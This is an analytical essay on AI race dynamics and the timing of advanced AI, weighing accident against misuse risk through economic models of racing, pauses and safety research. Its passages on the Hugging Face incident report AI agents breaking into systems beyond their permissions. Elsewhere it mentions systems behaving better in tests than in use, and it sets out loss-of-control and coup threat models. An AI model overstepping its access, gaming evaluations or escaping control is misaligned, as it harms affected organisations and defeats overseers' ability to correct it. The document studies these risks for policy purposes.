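*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of how competition makes developers careless. Each of n teams has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

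Two other numbers matter, enmity (e) and the upper limit on skill (μ). Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill ranges from 0 to μ, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose n teams are racing and none knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If e falls to 0.5,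 the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. But adding teams lowers the risk only when skill counts for much more than risk-taking.

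Even without a race, each project has some chance of failure. In an online debate about merging AI projects, one participant compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, three projects have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one. An opponent replied that one responsible project might make the others safer, by finding and sharing a safe method or by showing everyone that the usual methods are dangerous. The opponent later became more worried about races, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two better than six. Which side is right depends largely on whether a well-behaved AI can contain a badly behaved one, which is close to the question of whether M3 is true.

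In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Early arrival may therefore be a sign of many competitors, contrary to what Altman's argument about coordination suggests. In that case, short timelines and accidents are associated partly because competition causes both, and slowing every firm equally would leave that competition in place.

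In this model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are more firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with fewer firms it can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. The safer outcome is an exception to the claim that earlier arrival raises accident risk, but it assumes that firms can buy safety. If some safety research needs calendar time whatever a firm spends, as premise A2 states, the extra resources will help less than the model predicts.

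### When a firm would stop

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop might carry on.

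In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as at least one firm is pushing the technology beyond what exists, a disaster could end all profits for good. The risk of disaster at any moment, called the hazard, never falls as technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits they have.

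A firm whose rival has already stopped keeps going until the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. If profits would grow at 50 per cent per unit of progress, for example, the firm continues when the hazard is 30 per cent.

While both firms are still active, each may be afraid to stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the first point at which a firm level with its rival would want to stop if the rival had already stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, a firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, as long as they all see each other's decisions.

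In the model, competition also never makes a firm stop earlier than it would if its rival had never started, because a rival's progress never makes the firm's own further progress less worthwhile.

In one version of the model, firms compete for shares of a prize, and the ceiling is (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]. Here λ₀ is the initial hazard, κ is how fast it grows, β is how fast progress enlarges the prize, and γ is how strongly a firm's share depends on being ahead. The table uses β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, which come from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Its first row covers two firms that can commit to stopping together. They would stop when the hazard reaches β, because neither gains share from the other if both advance equally.

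| Situation | Technology when development stops | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms with a binding agreement | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never started | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Two level firms that stop at the ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The order of these percentages is informative, though they are not forecasts. Having no serious rival cuts the risk from 78 to 44 per cent, which supports the hope that advanced AI would be safer if it arrived early, with fewer competitors. A binding agreement between two rivals cuts the risk by more. Even the firm without a rival takes a very large risk, because it weighs disaster only against its own profits.

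The model includes no safety research, so it cannot show how a longer timeline would affect alignment. Fudenberg and Koh describe the disaster as if it strikes when technology crosses an unknown threshold. Then two races that end at the same level of technology are equally dangerous, even if one takes half as long. So if A1 and A2 are true, any benefit from having fewer rivals has to make up for the loss of safety work.

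### Slow news and low trust

Real companies can't see at once when a competitor stops, so in the second version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster becomes one of the possible outcomes, although the firms might still stop. If the average delay is short, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the ceiling. As the delay gets shorter, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

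In the paper's numerical example, technology is so dangerous that both firms would like to stop immediately. If the unit of time is a year, a year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Racing until disaster is then a possible outcome only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Companies can surely communicate faster than that, so slow news alone looks like a minor problem for technology this dangerous.

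Distrust makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, and that its rival can't tell. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. If that probability is below about 9 per cent, both firms always race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop together or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17 per cent, a rational firm has reason to stop first. At 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4.4 per cent.

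Faster news about a rival can make distrust more damaging, though even faster news helps. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. If news takes two and a half years to arrive on average, two rational firms can agree on a date and both stop. If the delay falls to one year, each would rather keep going and check whether the other really stopped, so neither stops. If it falls to six months, a rational firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. These numbers break one of the paper's conditions, that the profits of two racing firms grow more slowly than the discount rate, but values that meet the condition give the same pattern.

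Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, which seems to contradict the preceding argument. In their model, with two teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any skill levels, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both. But their teams learn how close the race is, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped. Publishing test scores might therefore encourage developers to take risks, while letting inspectors confirm that a training run has ended would help developers stop.

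The thresholds for trust are low because both firms know the hazard and agree that it exceeds the gains. But actual developers disagree about the danger. A company that thinks the risk is tiny will carry on when its rivals stop, and outsiders can't easily tell it from a crazy one. States probably have even more trouble because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong.

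They also describe a danger that is neither an accident nor misuse. A state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, especially if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself. Although it is hard to imagine the two leading countries, both nuclear-armed, going to war over something that still looks harmless, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might already fight over. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing also gives rivals a reason to attack. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about its survival would have every reason to stop it from being built.

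Fudenberg and Koh also consider dangers that remain after development stops, such as misuse by malicious people who keep the systems they already have. In this case, a firm stops only when the growth rate of its profits falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how much further progress would add to it, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. If r = 0.1, λ′ = 0.05 and the hazard is 0.1, the threshold is 25 per cent, so a firm whose profits would grow at 20 per cent stops. If the hazard is already 0.4, the threshold is only 10 per cent, and the same firm continues because it has less to lose. So if a long wait made the world much more dangerous through misuse, it might also make developers more reckless, and the extra time would reduce accidents less than it seems.

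### Racing for fear of misuse

A developer may also race because it fears what others would do with advanced AI. In one version of this argument, from 2023, whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, and if a cruel or authoritarian group gets it first, everyone else may lose their freedom for good. By this reasoning, a developer that trusts itself more than its competitors should try to build AGI first.

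Another strand of the argument is that, whoever its rivals are, a responsible developer should hurry to build a defensive AI that can protect the world through deterrence and surveillance, before weaker systems let almost anyone kill almost everyone. On this view, the developer should also release as little as possible in the meantime, because users keep finding ways around safeguards. This strategy applies the misuse half of the claim to a company's decisions, and it depends on M3 just as much.

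The person who set out the argument did not recommend acting on it, and thought that racing would make accidents more likely. A hurried developer fixes each fault in the quickest way that works, tests less, and has no time to find out how its models work internally. Restricting access helps against malicious users, but it doesn't stop a misaligned system from causing harm inside the company that built it.

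A developer may find racing worthwhile even if it thinks its rivals are only slightly worse than itself. A researcher who replied to the argument suggested, as an example, that hurrying might add 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for each percentage point it adds to the developer's share of the future. On those figures, racing is worthwhile if a rival's success would be more than 3 per cent as bad as a catastrophe (0.03 ÷ 1), or an enmity above 0.03 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms.

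Each developer's calculation holds only if the others don't speed up too. Suppose five developers each accept an extra 0.3 points of risk to raise their share by 10 points. If they all hurry equally, no share changes, but the total risk to the world rises by about 1.5 points. The same researcher concluded that telling companies the race is suicidal would not persuade them, and that it made more sense to persuade the public and politicians that a 10 per cent risk, or even 1 per cent, is unacceptable.

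A developer's trust in itself is a weak premise in any case. If five developers each believe they are the most trustworthy, at least four are wrong, and the one that is right feels no more certain than the others. Good intentions are also not enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to, and Anthropic's audits missed serious misbehaviour in its own models. A developer that means well but loses control of its AI has not protected anyone from misuse. The argument succeeds only if the developer has better intentions than its rivals and is about as competent at safety as they are while in a hurry.

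The trust also has to last, because the people who later control the lead may not be the ones who promised to be cautious. A company's board can replace its managers, investors can press for profits, and a government can take over the project once it realises how valuable it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should build a lead and then use part of it for safety if necessary. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the American government will want to do so. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, though it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI.

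If a company releases as little as possible, fewer people can misuse its systems, but fewer people find faults in them, and outsiders know less about how far ahead the company is.

### Obedient systems in few hands

M1 and M2 concern malicious actors who get hold of capable AI over time. But the people best placed to misuse advanced AI may be those who have it first, such as a company's leaders, a head of state, or a few engineers who control the system.

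Seizing a country by force normally requires the cooperation of thousands of people, including soldiers to hold the streets, officials to pass on orders, and technicians to keep the networks running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could do much of this work, and if it obeyed only the people in control of it, they would need hardly anyone else's consent. Successful alignment does not prevent this, because a system that does exactly what its developers intend is more useful to a developer who intends a coup.

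Such a group also needs to be far enough ahead that nobody else's AI can stop it. Progress near the end may be very fast, which would make a short lead matter more. If AI speeds up research tenfold, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture of a century of progress in a decade, a company four months ahead has the advantage that a 40-month lead would have given it before. If advanced AI arrives early, there may be fewer companies able to resist, and governments will have had less time to make rules about who can give the systems orders. A slow takeoff, which Altman hoped an early start would bring, would make a four-month lead less dangerous.

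Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. That is a reason for democracies to keep ahead of China, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Katzke and Futerman list three main risks of a race: war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. So the fear that the winner could rule everyone else applies to one's own side as well as to a rival.

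The opposite worry is that if advanced AI arrives later, a larger number of authoritarian states will have it. Such a state could use it to watch its citizens and replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot at them, so its people might never be able to remove their rulers. This is a serious drawback of waiting if those states are catching up, but an early arrival doesn't prevent it by itself. A country that is six months behind will have advanced AI six months later unless the leader stops it through intimidation, sabotage or war. To keep authoritarian states from getting the technology, the leader would need the kind of power over other countries that makes a monopoly dangerous.

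The two outcomes also differ in scale. Several states with advanced AI might each oppress their own people but stop one another from ruling the world. A single group with no equals could rule everyone, and nobody outside its control would be left to help undo it. However, several armed rivals could fight, whereas a single decent government might keep the peace and give its power back, so the case for an early monopoly depends on the government being decent.

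The number of developers affects theft differently from seizures of power. The participant who proposed the urn also gave an example involving a spy, who has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the AI if there is a single well-guarded project. With three projects and a 33 per cent chance of stealing it from each, the chance of at least one theft rises to 70 per cent. Having fewer projects helps here, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the other developers' strength doesn't protect the one with the weakest security.

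Other leading developers may be the best protection against a seizure of power. Suppose each leading developer has a 2 per cent chance of containing a group that attempts one. If there is only one developer and half of all attempts succeed, the risk of a successful seizure is 1 per cent. With five developers, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6 per cent, so the risk is below 1 per cent if rivals defeat more than about nine attempts in ten. Having fewer leading developers reduces misuse by thieves and terrorists, but it may increase misuse by the developers themselves or the governments that control them. An early arrival that reduced the number of leading developers would lower misuse overall only if the reduction outweighed the increase, which it probably wouldn't if one developer were far enough ahead to ignore the rest.

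## Weighing the two risks in one model

To weigh accidents against misuse, an analyst has to estimate how much each risk changes with another year of delay. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. State risk accumulates over time. For example, each year without a defence against asteroids adds another year's chance of an impact. Step risk, now often called transition risk, comes with a change, such as first running a superintelligent AI, and people face it once, however long they have waited.

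*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by Stephen McAleese, treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a transition risk. The danger would jump when the first such system appeared and then stop growing, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned system could prevent any others. Misuse before that point is mostly a state risk, which builds up over time. These categories fit closely enough to let us calculate the trade-off, although AI agents already cause accidents during testing and the arrival of advanced AI could bring a burst of new weapons.

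### When waiting stops helping

Damon Binder published a very simple model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among the forerunners of his own. Humanity has to survive until it deploys a superintelligent system, and then the deployment has to go well. Let S(T) be the chance of surviving until year T, and a(T) the chance that a deployment in year T ends in catastrophe. The chance that everything goes well is

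Q(T) = S(T) × [1 − a(T)].

If the background hazard, the yearly rate of all other catastrophes, is m, then S shrinks at the rate m. Meanwhile 1 − a grows as safety improves, at the proportional rate −a′/(1 − a), where a′ is the yearly change in a. Waiting therefore raises Q as long as

−a′(T)/(1 − a(T)) > m.

For example, if another year of work would raise the chance of a good deployment from 80 to 82 per cent, the extra year is worthwhile if the chance of some other catastrophe during that year is below about 2.4 per cent.

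In Binder's example, the deployment risk falls by 10 per cent of its value each year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting longer stops lowering the total risk once the deployment risk reaches m/(m + r), where m is the background hazard and r is the rate at which the deployment risk falls. Here that is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. If the deployment risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait in this example is about 30 years.

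The rule also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some positive minimum, people should deploy eventually, however dangerous the system, because one of the other catastrophes is certain to happen if they never do.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival will accept more risk than humanity should. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, its risk threshold is 0.01/0.11, or about 9 per cent. It would deploy more than 20 years earlier than Binder's rule implies for humanity as a whole, even if it judged the system's danger correctly.

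### Adding misuse

Binder's background hazard can include misuse, but in his model a successful deployment ends that hazard. This assumption is the strongest form of M3, and the following extension drops it. The extension is unpublished and uses invented numbers for illustration.

Let m(T) be the hazard of catastrophic misuse in year T if advanced AI has not arrived by then, and n(T) the hazard in the same year if it has. Delaying the arrival by a short time means living with m instead of n for that time. If everything else stays the same, the delay helps as long as

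−a′(T)/(1 − a(T)) > m(T) − n(T).

The left side is the proportional gain in safety, as before. The right side is the misuse that an earlier arrival would have prevented.

Suppose accident risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, so that a(T) = 0.2e^(−0.1T), and that arrival ends misuse (n = 0). If the misuse hazard stays at 0.2 per cent a year, the best delay is about 23 years. If it instead grows from 0.2 per cent at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, as more groups get capable systems and learn to use them, the best delay is about 6 years. The table gives the accident risk at arrival and the total chance of a catastrophe of either kind.

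| Years until arrival | Accident risk at arrival | Total risk, constant misuse hazard | Total risk, growing misuse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| 6 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 9.2% | 18.4% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 7.3% | 47.2% |
| 23 | 2.0% | 6.4% | over 99% |

The hazard cannot realistically keep growing this way for 23 years, because by then somebody would be causing a catastrophe about twice a year. But even over ten years, the growth makes arriving late riskier than arriving equally early. Arriving four years after the best date adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 2.9 for arriving four years before it.

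These results depend on M3. If half of the growing hazard persists after advanced AI arrives, an earlier arrival prevents only the other half, and the best delay rises from 6 years to about 7.7. If n is at least as large as m, perhaps because followers get advanced AI before anyone has built defences against it, the trade-off disappears, and delay reduces both risks for as long as safety work makes any progress.

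The formula also assumes that each year of delay lengthens the misuse window by a full year. If the window lengthens by only half a year, perhaps because the first dangerous systems come later too, each year of delay adds half as much misuse risk. With the constant hazard, the best delay then rises from 23 years to 30. An analyst therefore needs to estimate both m and how much a policy would lengthen the misuse window.

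Slower safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With the constant hazard, cutting progress from 10 per cent a year to 2 lengthens the best delay to 39 years, because people need longer to make the system safe. With progress of only 0.5 per cent a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting improves safety too little to justify even a small misuse hazard. With the growing hazard, cutting progress from 10 per cent to 2 shortens the best delay from 6 years to 2.8. So believing that alignment is going slowly isn't necessarily a reason to want a long timeline.

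### How dangerous a year of waiting is

McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He then compared that yearly reduction with estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

The estimated state risks were tiny. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. McAleese added up risks like these and got about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the yearly gain from alignment research. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for advanced AI without adding much risk.

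New technologies are a bigger problem. Ord's estimates for this century include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers caused by people, and 1 in 50 for other dangers caused by people. Together they total about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese treats these as transition risks too, because they arrive with particular inventions. If advanced AI came first, it might help people manage the other risks, which is a reason to hurry. But hurrying would leave less time for alignment and could raise total risk.

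Spread evenly over the century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 percentage points a year, still less than a tenth of McAleese's yearly gain. But if AI gives more people the ability to make a pathogen, much of the danger from engineered pandemics could fall in the few years before advanced AI. The growing hazard represents this situation.

The guesses by Forethought's two contributors, mainly about war and biological weapons, give another rough basis for m. They imply 0.1 to 0.2 points of extra risk for each year that AI arrives later. This is close to the constant hazard in the illustration, although the contributors weren't estimating the effect of a delay.

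Most of these figures cover only disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be the worst attack in history but might not count. Including such attacks would raise m, perhaps by a lot, but an analyst who includes them should also include accidents of the same size, which would raise a. Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe therefore doesn't automatically favour either half of the claim.

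McAleese also assumes that alignment research makes steady progress until the problem is solved after about 50 years. This assumption matters if the background hazard is high. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year, reducing AI risk by one percentage point a year would justify waiting the full 50 years, because the proportional gain never falls below the hazard. If AI risk instead fell by 2 per cent of its current value each year, the first year's gain would still be one point, but later gains would shrink, and the best delay would be about 20 years. McAleese expects diminishing returns eventually, but thinks growth in the field and better knowledge of what advanced AI will look like might offset them.

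### Whose lives count

Binder's model is about securing humanity's long-term future, so ordinary deaths do not affect its result. Bostrom instead counts the expected years of life of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400. This is how long they would live on average if everyone's chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

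Bostrom then lets safety improve over time, and the result looks much like Binder's. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07 per cent), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If r is 10 per cent, the threshold is about 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in Binder's example. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, people should wait 30 years by Binder's rule and about three and a half months by Bostrom's.

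Misuse has little effect on this calculation. A misuse hazard of 0.2 per cent a year is small compared with the 2.5 per cent of people who already die each year. Adding it would remove only those three and a half months of waiting. Bostrom's case for an early launch is therefore mainly about disease and old age, and someone can accept it while doubting that early arrival reduces the risk from terrorists.

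He also varies the model's assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best delay in the same example rises to about 2.4 years, because the distant centuries count for less. The best delay is also longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives, and shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch. The best date also differs between people. An 80-year-old has less time to wait than a 20-year-old, so giving extra weight to the old and the sick makes the best launch date earlier.

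In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, even though much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed their importance. He also accuses Bostrom of replacing people's preferences with their well-being. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, let alone a 95 per cent chance. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent, whereas Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

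Bostrom says that he considers only existing people, that the impersonal view needs separate work, and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. He has defended the paper as working out one component of a more complicated moral view. That is reasonable, but the component he chose largely determines the answer. In the simplest version of his model, it would be right to launch a system that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person.

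A modest concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might live after them. In the example above, they would then wait about 10.7 years instead of three and a half months, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 7 per cent. This result seems more relevant to policy than either extreme, since most people care about what happens after their deaths but would not give up everything for it.

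The economist Charles Jones reached a similar result in a 2024 model. In Bostrom's account of it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. If the AI only makes people richer, the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate much more risk.

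### Speed as a danger in itself

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask how fast technology in general should advance to minimize the chance of a catastrophe. They object that many models compare growth with a perfectly safe world in which nothing changes. If dangerous technology already exists, a world without growth is also risky. Progress may bring a technical solution. It also makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety, so risk first rises with wealth and then falls. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

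They distinguish state risk from transition risk. Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so less state risk. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains the effect on transition risk. If faster growth only brings dangerous experiments forward, total transition risk stays the same. But if doing experiments twice as fast more than doubles the danger per year, acceleration increases transition risk. The safest speed is then finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

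An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the present speed of progress is 1, and the world has to get through ten years' worth of progress at that speed. The state hazard is 0.4 per cent a year at any speed, while the transition hazard is 0.1 per cent a year at the present speed and rises with the square of the speed. At speed g the progress takes 10/g years, so the total hazard is 4/g + g per cent. That is 5 per cent at the present speed, 4 per cent at twice the speed and 5 per cent again at four times the speed, so doubling the speed is best. If the yearly transition hazard rose only in proportion to speed, it would add up to 1 per cent at every speed, and faster would always be safer.

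The accident half of the claim is, in effect, that transition risk rises disproportionately with speed because faster developers have done less safety work before each step. Anyone who accepts A1 and A2 therefore cannot use the simpler version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to show that faster AI development is safer.

Another difficulty is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about technology as a whole. In their 2024 version, they specify that the acceleration is the same in every sector, and they list extreme policy failures among the conditions under which acceleration would typically raise risk. Companies that bring forward advanced AI don't speed up vaccine factories, regulators and hospital security by the same amount. Unless those catch up soon afterwards, the paper provides little support for speeding up AI alone.

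### When a pause helps most

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has a superintelligent system, so safety researchers work with weaker ones. In the second, a developer has one but has not fully deployed it, so researchers can study it and use it in their work. Bostrom expects safety progress in the second phase to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, roughly the same as in the first phase for several years, and very slow after that.

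In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly through the first phase and then pause for a few months or years in the second, when each month of work removes the most risk. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan partly matches Altman's preference for a short timeline and a slow takeoff, though the reasons differ.

The world might become more dangerous just as the second phase begins. Bostrom mentions that systems slightly weaker than superintelligence could lead to the spread of biological weapons, drone swarms, political chaos and war. This is the closest his paper comes to including a growing misuse hazard, though some of these dangers are not misuse. When he doubles the death rate in the second phase, the best pauses become only moderately shorter. The first months of safety work remove so much risk that pausing for them is usually worthwhile even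 in a dangerous world.

Other companies may not wait that long. Bostrom acknowledges that the leader is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused would soon have to resume or be overtaken unless its rivals agreed to pause too. If the rivals caught up, they would also have superintelligent systems, and the misuse hazard might more than double.

Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a decision that depends on tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and starts by giving equal weight to seven possibilities, from a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe to 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the developer tests the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

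Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but not a moderately dangerous one. If the system doesn't improve between tests, one with an 80 per cent risk would pass three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, while one with a 20 per cent risk would pass 51 per cent of the time and one with a 10 per cent risk 73 per cent of the time. Even these crude tests help, since the developer can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. But this requires that the developer is willing to act on a failure and that the system doesn't behave better in tests than it will in use.

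In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan reaches a different conclusion about the timing of a pause. Gan models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all intellectual work. In the model, if development proceeds at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in irreversible loss of control. Both numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

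Gan's model has state and transition risk within the takeoff itself. Running a model of a given capability is dangerous for every month it runs, and moving to a stronger one is dangerous however long the move takes. The monthly hazard is

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each unit of further progress, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Research done early protects every later model, so its value depends on how much danger is still ahead.

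A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of running the present model for another month. This is close to Binder's rule, except that the danger of waiting now comes from the AI itself. At the start of the takeoff, the hazard ahead totals 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 per cent risk. A month of safety research at the usual effort adds about 0.086 to S, which lowers the hazard ahead by 0.119, while running the present model for that month adds only 0.002. Towards the end, the current model is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so from about month 16 of the 18, a pause with the usual safety effort does more harm than good.

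Gan finds that starting a pause later is better mainly if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, a one-year pause works best if it starts after about nine months. But in this scenario, the timing matters much less than the pause itself. Starting at once lowers the risk from 75 to 30 per cent, and starting at the best time lowers it to 27 per cent.

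Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about whether a finished system is dangerous before its developer fully deploys it. Bostrom's second phase is attractive because researchers can study the system with little danger beyond the ordinary risks of waiting. In Gan's model, running the system is itself dangerous. The Hugging Face incident supports Gan, since OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was testing them. A system under study would have to be much better isolated than those agents were for Bostrom's late pause to be as safe as he assumes.

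### When safety research may not work

Binder, McAleese and Bostrom all treat the rate of safety progress as known, at least in their basic models. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate.

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the total monthly hazard below 4.9 per cent and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without safety work, running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so researchers must halve the hazard nearly six times. If a lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgements. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the lab has 30 (the original 18 plus the extra year). If safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

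In Gan's solution, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then does the development it would have done anyway. Since computing power quadruples during that year, this development takes an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for more safety work. The lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the fitted value. At that level, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers receive no service until development ends, and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had over five years.

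If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make accidents more likely, because the lab makes the same dangerous advances but spends longer running dangerous models along the way. Gan tests a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and reserves a quarter for safety. When safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. So if A1 is false, a longer takeoff can be worse for accidents as well as misuse.

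Even if safety research is useless, an early pause can still help, because the lab resumes with more computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The benefit comes from compute overhang, which is usually an argument against pausing. This result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on speed. If rushing makes an advance more dangerous, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second case, faster progress after the pause could cancel the gain.

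The model covers only loss of control, not misuse. In its main scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving capability researchers' computing power to safety lowers the risk of losing control from 75 to 15 per cent. By a rough calculation, the extra year would need to carry a 71 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse to cancel that gain. Someone who accepts the 75 per cent estimate therefore has little reason to worry about the misuse that a delay would add.

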